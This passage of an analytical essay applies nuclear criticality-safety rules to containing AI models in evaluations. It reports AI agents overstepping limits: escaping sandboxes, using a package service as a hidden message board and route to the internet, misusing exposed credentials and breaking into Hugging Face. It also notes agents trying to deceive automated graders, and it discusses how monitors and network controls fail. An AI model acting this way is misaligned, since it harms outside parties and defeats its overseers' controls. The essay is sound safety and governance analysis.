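OpenAI's two network layers are another possible pair. They have an advantage over a monitor because a network barrier doesn't have to judge what the model is trying to do. A reviewer would need to know whether any one setting, account or service could open both layers, as the package service opened the network boundary in July. OpenAI is trying to close such routes and to stop workloads from changing their own boundaries. If it succeeds, its design would come closer to two engineered barriers than any other published design, and the reasoning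 monitor would add a way to detect the first barrier's failure before the second fails.

### A test that needs the internet

A test that gives the model internet access deliberately gives up isolation as a control. Another control has to make it unlikely that an attack reaches people outside the test, and the monitor can't count as both controls.

Under its August practices, Anthropic handles these tests case by case for unreleased models. It works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt runs in which the model acts outside its declared scope. This condition is sensible, but it describes one control. Under the nuclear rule, one control would be enough only if it had no credible way to fail.

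Models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 July runs. To keep the expected number of accidents in a similar series down to 0.01, a lone monitor could miss no more than about one in 1,000 runs with unsanctioned actions. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 such runs, with the monitor catching every one.

The published results are much less precise than that. In preliminary experiments on some of the runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's system for reviewing risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. A long attack gives the system many chances to flag something, so it may miss whole runs far less often than it misses single actions. But OpenAI does not report how often the system misses the first action that harms somebody, which is the figure that matters.

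A list of approved destinations could be the second control. OpenAI restricts outgoing connections in this way, and AISI has tightened its own control of internet access. Such a list works well against an attack on an arbitrary company, but less well against misuse of the sites a tester is most likely to approve, because it does not necessarily limit what a model does on them. The most serious attack in AISI's test was on a project hosted on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and the malicious package in Anthropic's test spread through a public software registry.

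Limits on a model's tools have a similar weakness. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that had worked around a limit on their web-fetching tool, and others that had reached data behind a fee or an access token. The real-world impact was minimal, but if a model treats a restriction as an obstacle, the restriction's failure is hard to count as unlikely.

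The remaining option is a stored copy of the web, which provides pages to read but no live system to attack. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted this approach in October for training its most advanced models. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. The announcement covers training, but OpenAI's plan of action also allows high-risk evaluations to use stored pages. A stored copy would provide many of the tools and documents a tester might want, but it turns the internet test back into a sealed one, so it helps only if the test never needed a live connection.

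It also has a drawback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said in October that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the security benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. Complete disconnection goes further than using stored pages, but his objection explains why developers kept connections that a criticality engineer would have wanted to remove.

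None of the four publications clearly provides two independent controls for a test that needs live access. AISI's combination of network restrictions and live monitoring comes closest. It could qualify if the restrictions alone would stop every harmful action the monitor might miss, but a tester would have to show this for each test.

### A helpful-only model

A sealed test of a helpful-only model has the same two candidate controls as any other sealed test. Removing the model's refusals doesn't reduce the number of controls, because the model's restraint should not be counted as one.

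Testing a model without safety training may still raise the risk. If safety training would have prevented nine out of ten attempts to attack a real system, then without it the same two controls must stop ten times as many attempts, and ten times as many get through.

None of the four publications reports an experiment on containing a helpful-only model. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's finding that the instructions and surrounding software of its public products can make a model far less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not say that the result would hold for a model with no trained refusals.

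Messages from other agents may also compete with a model's instructions. OpenAI lists such messages among the causes of its incident because they led other agents away from their assigned goals. A model that has lost its refusals might be more willing to act on a harmful suggestion from another agent, although this is conjecture.

The choice of monitor also matters more in an offensive test. Anthropic's practices allow a monitor based on a model or on fixed rules, and they don't require a monitoring model to differ from the one under test. If a tester used the same helpful-only model as both subject and monitor, the monitor might also go along with a harmful plan, much as two devices running the same software share its faults.

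*Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and UK AISI drew much the same lesson from its own incident. This advice suits offensive tests well, and a sealed test with two sound outside controls could follow it. With live internet access, only network restrictions and a monitor would constrain a helpful-only model, so the doubts about internet tests are stronger here.

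### Why prompts and later reviews are weak second controls

Stating the scope in the prompt takes little effort, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that a clear statement prevents some attacks. A model told "You do not have internet access" may take a working connection as evidence that the internet is simulated. The new wording, "You should not access the internet", fixes this fault because it remains a valid instruction whether or not the connection works.

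But a prompt is an administrative control, and both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes disregarded such limits in AISI's simulations.

A mistake in a prompt also spreads further than an operator's mistake, such as misreading a limit once when tired, because a tester can copy the faulty prompt into thousands of runs.

Reviews after the run cannot prevent the accidents they find, but they can reduce the number of later runs exposed to the same fault. In the overlap formula, they shorten τ, the time that a hidden failure lasts, so they improve a pair of controls but do not count as one of the two.

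Even that benefit depends on how much the reviewers read. Before the summer, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and its four incidents involved seven runs. A random sample of one transcript in 100 would have had about a 7 per cent chance of including any of the seven, and a sample of one in ten would have had just over a 50 per cent chance. A reviewer would still have had to recognise a real intrusion in a log full of simulated ones. Anthropic's later search showed that automated tools can scan everything, but it took place more than six months after the first incident.

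### Does tight isolation understate what models can do?

The main objection to this isolation is that it could make the test misleading. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test establishes a lower bound on what the model can do. A failed test does not show that the model lacks the skill. If isolation removes tools that a real attacker would have, the measured bound falls, and a developer might release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. That mistake could harm many more people than one escaped test.

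AISI had this in mind when it gave its models the internet access a human attacker would have, which it describes as common practice in frontier AI evaluation. The argument is reasonable, and AISI has a particular duty not to underestimate dangerous abilities because it exists to warn governments about them.

None of the four publishers gives a figure for how much internet access adds to a model's score, so its effect is less clear. The evidence on computing budgets is better. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability and even how fast the field appears to move. In July 2026 the institute warned that lower-budget tests risk underestimating models and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This supports the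 general worry about convenient but unrealistic tests. It also means that some of the underestimate comes from limited computing rather than isolation, and a tester can reduce that part by allowing more computing inside a sealed environment.

Internet access can also inflate a score. The US standards agency NIST describes a test in which agents had to fix old faults in public software. The agents had internet access so that they could install the components they needed, but some used it to look at newer versions of the code in which the faults were already fixed. OpenAI's agents similarly went to Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. Although open access makes a test more realistic, a high score may therefore show that the model is good at finding answers rather than at the skill the tester meant to measure.

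AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. AISI still wants its new network controls to preserve as much realism as the evaluations need.

Anthropic went further on 9 October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding actions that it considers much less severe than the July incidents. In some of them, Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In August the company had still been willing to consider internet access case by case for outside evaluators. By October it no longer thought the existing controls were good enough, at least for its own tests.

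AISI accepts some risk to strangers for a better measurement, provided that someone has argued for it and a monitor is running, whereas Anthropic accepts a possibly worse measurement until it has better controls. The double contingency principle doesn't determine how much a good measurement is worth, but nuclear practice limits when a single protection is enough. ANSI/ANS-8.10 allows a single protection where shielding protects people from the accident. In a test on the live internet, the people at risk are outside the laboratory, have no shielding, and don't know that the test is taking place. A need for realism may be a good reason to run such a test, but it doesn't replace a second control.

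## What should happen when one control is found to have failed?

A test that starts with two controls can lose one partway through without anyone getting hurt. In a nuclear plant, that loss is still a reportable event, because until someone restores the control, one more failure could cause an accident.

The US reporting rules followed a near miss. NRC (1991) describes an upset in May 1991 at a fuel plant, where enriched uranium built up in tanks of a safe shape. When those tanks filled, workers moved the contents into a tank of unsafe shape, sometimes without measuring the uranium first, and then into a second unsafe tank. Operators had noticed the upset late on an evening shift, but nobody shut the process down until about 5:30 the next morning. At 7:00, a measurement showed a high concentration of uranium in the second unsafe tank. The plant told the NRC at about 3:45 that afternoon. There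 was no chain reaction, and the plant spent several days removing the uranium.

The agency suspected that other plants were also paying too little attention to failed controls. In Bulletin 91-01, it asked them all to explain how they would evaluate and report such failures.

### The NRC's deadlines

The 1991 bulletin called for an immediate report whenever a plant lost control of a parameter such as mass or concentration. Plants objected that some losses involve too little uranium to matter, and NRC (1993) narrowed the rule. A four-hour deadline now applied only if the plant relied mainly on limiting moderation, or if more than 45 per cent of the smallest critical mass was involved. Even then, it applied only in certain cases, such as when the plant could not restore double contingency within four hours or could not readily tell how serious an unexpected event was. Plants had to report other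 violations of double contingency within 24 hours, even if they restored control at once.

Suppose operators find the overflow drain blocked on the imaginary tank of uranium solution. The tank holds 300 grams of U-235, which is below 45 per cent of the smallest critical mass (about 360 grams). The plant must report the blockage within a day, even though nothing has spilled and the uranium is well below critical. If strong solution had also got past the detector and brought the total to 630 grams, the plant would have four hours to report, unless it could restore both protections within that time.

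When one plant asked about a workstation that loses four of its six controls, the NRC answered that the loss is not reportable if the remaining two still satisfy double contingency. The number of controls lost therefore does not decide whether a plant must report.

A regulation that took effect in October 2000 sets stricter reporting deadlines for plants that must carry out a full safety analysis. Under eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 70*, the government's online text of the rule, a plant has one hour to report a criticality accident or a finding that no designated control remains to prevent a particular accident, even if that accident has not happened. It has 24 hours if the loss of a control leaves its protection below the required level, or if it discovers that it is in a state that its analysis did not cover and that fails the same requirement. A written report must follow within 60 days.

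The time limit starts when someone who should understand the problem sees it or hears about it, according to NRC's *FCSS Interim Staff Guidance-12, Revision 1*. A plant that cannot decide whether the one-hour rule applies should assume it does. In one of the guide's examples, a plant discovered that it had calibrated a gas detector with an out-of-date standard. The plant had to assume the detector was degraded, so it reported the loss. It later established that the detector would have worked and withdrew the report.

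### Stopping and restarting

Reporting a failed control doesn't make a process safe, and the 1991 bulletin reminded plants to correct problems promptly whether or not they had to report them. The American Nuclear Society's *Administrative Practices for Nuclear Criticality Safety* (ANSI/ANS-8.19, 2014, reaffirmed in 2024) is the standard for managing this work. It makes managers responsible for safety and tells them to appoint criticality specialists, who should be as independent as practicable of the people running the process.

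DOE (2010) lists questions for assessors to use when checking a site against the 2005 edition. Assessors check whether specialists go to the scene after a violation, how they determine which controls remain, and whether they put any recommended immediate fix in writing and get approval from a colleague and a manager. Assessors also check whether the site tracks minor violations, because several small ones may point to a larger problem. The questions are not requirements and do not set a fixed time for stopping work.

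The rule for restarting is firmer, since the 2005 edition of ANSI/ANS-8.19 requires an independent review of the safety evaluation before an operation starts. If a plant replaces a failed control with something different, the process analysis requirement in ANSI/ANS-8.1 applies to the new arrangement too. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues Clarification on ANSI/ANS-8.19-2005* (2009) accepts a qualified colleague, a consultant or a committee as the independent reviewer, provided that the reviewer knows both the physics and the operation. It adds that the main concern should be whether the analyst understood the full range of normal and abnormal conditions.

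An AI developer could combine these practices into one rule. When a control it relies on fails, the developer would stop the affected tests unless two independent controls remain, and restart them only after someone independent has reviewed the repaired setup. This adapts nuclear practice rather than copying it, since the NRC's deadlines are for reporting and restoring protection.

### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

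The warnings before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face are a practical test of this rule. OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in the spring. On 8 May, an agent given an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to get online through the shared package service. Five days later, agents in separate runs were finding each other's notes on the service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet.

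Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and noticed disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it. Also on 26 May, agents in a separate research workload used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. This was an unauthorised action on a real outside system, although OpenAI has no evidence linking it to the July break-in.

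On 26 June, agents in a cyber test gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents kept their access until their own activity took the service offline late on 4 July.

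Responders then found the compromise, took the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version online less than five and a half hours after opening a security incident. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

| Date | What staff had found | What OpenAI did | What the working rule would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Disallowed internet access and messages between agents | Reports no stop | Stop the affected runs |
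| 27 June | Agents using the package service to move through the network | Let the test continue | Stop the test |
| 5 July | Package service compromised at administrator level | Took the service offline | Stop, as OpenAI did |
| 7 July | Known weaknesses blocked | Resumed cyber tests | Stay stopped until an independent review confirms two controls |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert | Stop at once |

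On this reading, work would have stopped on 26 May, six weeks before the July incident began. The evidence for that date is weaker than for the others, because OpenAI dates the team's observation only approximately and does not describe how much the team understood. But the team did not need to know why the agents were online to see that the network boundary meant to keep them off the internet had failed.

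The alert on 27 June came from a cyber test, and responders knew that agents were using a permitted service in a way nobody had planned. Under the NRC's 1993 criteria, an unexpected event of unclear severity is itself a reason for an urgent report, so a plant does not get extra time because it is unsure how severe the event is.

OpenAI already knew of the break-in by 19 July. Two days earlier, it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI stopped the tests after the alert, but other work continued. It reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found one more version still in use on 29 July.

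### How much of this is hindsight?

In hindsight, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. Alerts are also common in hacking tests, so the on-call staff may have thought the test was working as intended.

The risk was already partly known, however. In May, METR published a review of AI agents at four developers, including OpenAI, that documented 44 incidents, some of them sandbox escapes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

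Stopping on 27 June might not have prevented the later break-in, because OpenAI could have made the same repairs a week earlier and restarted with the same undiscovered flaw. After the rebuild, the service rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses, which was reassuring.

The restart on 7 July is therefore the most useful date to examine. No reviewer could have been expected to know about the flaw that agents found on 8 July. But agents had just taken over this service, so a reviewer could reasonably have asked what would protect the outside world if they found another way through it. The network controls would not have protected it, because they allowed the service to connect to the internet, so the rebuilt arrangement failed the double contingency test even if every known flaw was fixed.

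Delay also caused a problem that has no equivalent in a uranium plant. In May the research model was still learning to use the route through the package service, and stopping the affected runs then would have closed that route.

Stopping for every strange action would make hacking tests almost impossible to run. Fuel plants complained of a similar problem in the early 1990s, and the NRC responded by tying its deadlines to the loss of protection. A developer could similarly list the controls each test relies on and stop the test when one of them fails. The NRC lets a plant count only the controls on the plant's own list, which prevents staff from finding a convenient substitute after something has gone wrong.

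OpenAI is writing a protocol that moves in this direction. It will set triggers for escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, both of which had occurred by the end of May. It will also specify who can pause work and who can approve a restart. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if paged staff do not respond. The published plan does not require the person who approves a restart to be independent of the team that wants the results.

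### Who can confirm that two controls exist?

A developer can count a control that does not exist, as Anthropic did when it believed that its partner's test environment was sealed.

Nuclear plants have several layers of checking. The NRC inspects the commercial plants it licenses. In 1993 it also gave fuel plants 60 days to state under oath that their reporting procedures met its criteria or had been revised to do so. At the government's own sites, DOE tells assessors to tour the facility, interview staff and watch the work, because reviewing paperwork alone may miss important problems entirely. Assessors also ask whether someone confirms, before operations start, that the engineered controls are in place and match the design.

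The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal agency, examined three DOE sites for its *Nuclear Criticality Safety Review* (2025). Its staff read safety evaluations, interviewed workers and observed operations. They found no imminent danger, but concluded that the loss of experienced people had weakened how sites put controls into practice. At Los Alamos, the number of qualified criticality safety engineers, excluding subcontractors, had fallen from 19 to 11 by the end of 2022.

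Even this system misses failures. DNFSB staff found in *Violations of the Nuclear Safety Basis* (2026) that sites do not always recognise or report work outside their approved safety limits, and that some practices allowed facilities to operate for "potentially unlimited periods". Inspections also help only if they happen often enough. Regulators had not visited Wood River Junction or Tokaimura for months or years before the accidents there.

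The closest AI equivalent so far is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

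A uranium plant can similarly be safe because it has too little material to go critical. But a plant can limit how much uranium it holds, whereas AI developers are trying to make their models more capable, so METR's reassurance might not hold for the next model.

The review also shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider relying on published documents would have overestimated that control. However, METR was assessing a broad claim about risk, not checking whether a particular hacking test had two working controls. Unlike a regulator, it also cannot order a company to stop.

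According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to have wider access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such an investigation would establish which safeguards were active at the time. It could take weeks or months, so it would be better suited to finding causes than to approving a restart.

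Outside auditors may soon do some of the routine checking. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December under a voluntary White House accord. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know what needs checking. An auditor could help most by inspecting the network settings and monitors of a real test, as a nuclear reviewer walks through a plant.

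### Do state laws cover near misses?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in California, where the law has applied since January 2026, and 72 hours in New York, where it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect at the same time as New York's.

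California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers few near misses. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
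- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The fourth requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The open connection in Anthropic's tests would not qualify by itself, because it came from a misunderstanding between two companies. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Its agents got around network controls and sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Whether this counts as deceiving the developer is arguable, and the case would qualify only if it were also shown to have increased the risk of catastrophe.

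New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 with a broader definition, which included critical failures of technical or administrative controls if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That is much closer to the nuclear approach, although it still requires more than the loss of one control. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, so New York and Illinois probably leave much the same gap.

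The length of the reporting deadline also matters. Even if the alert on 27 June had been reportable, a 15-day limit would have run until 12 July, when OpenAI's agents were already inside Hugging Face. A 72-hour limit would have ended on 30 June, a week before the cyber tests resumed.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and do not depend on an incident. An annual audit could confirm that a developer has a sound procedure for setting up tests, but not that the procedure worked for a test configured last week, so the developer would still need its own independent reviewer.

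Reports of near misses would also help other developers. The NRC uses plants' reports to warn other plants about the same problem. Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own incident in Irregular's environments, but developers that don't share a supplier would need another way to warn each other.
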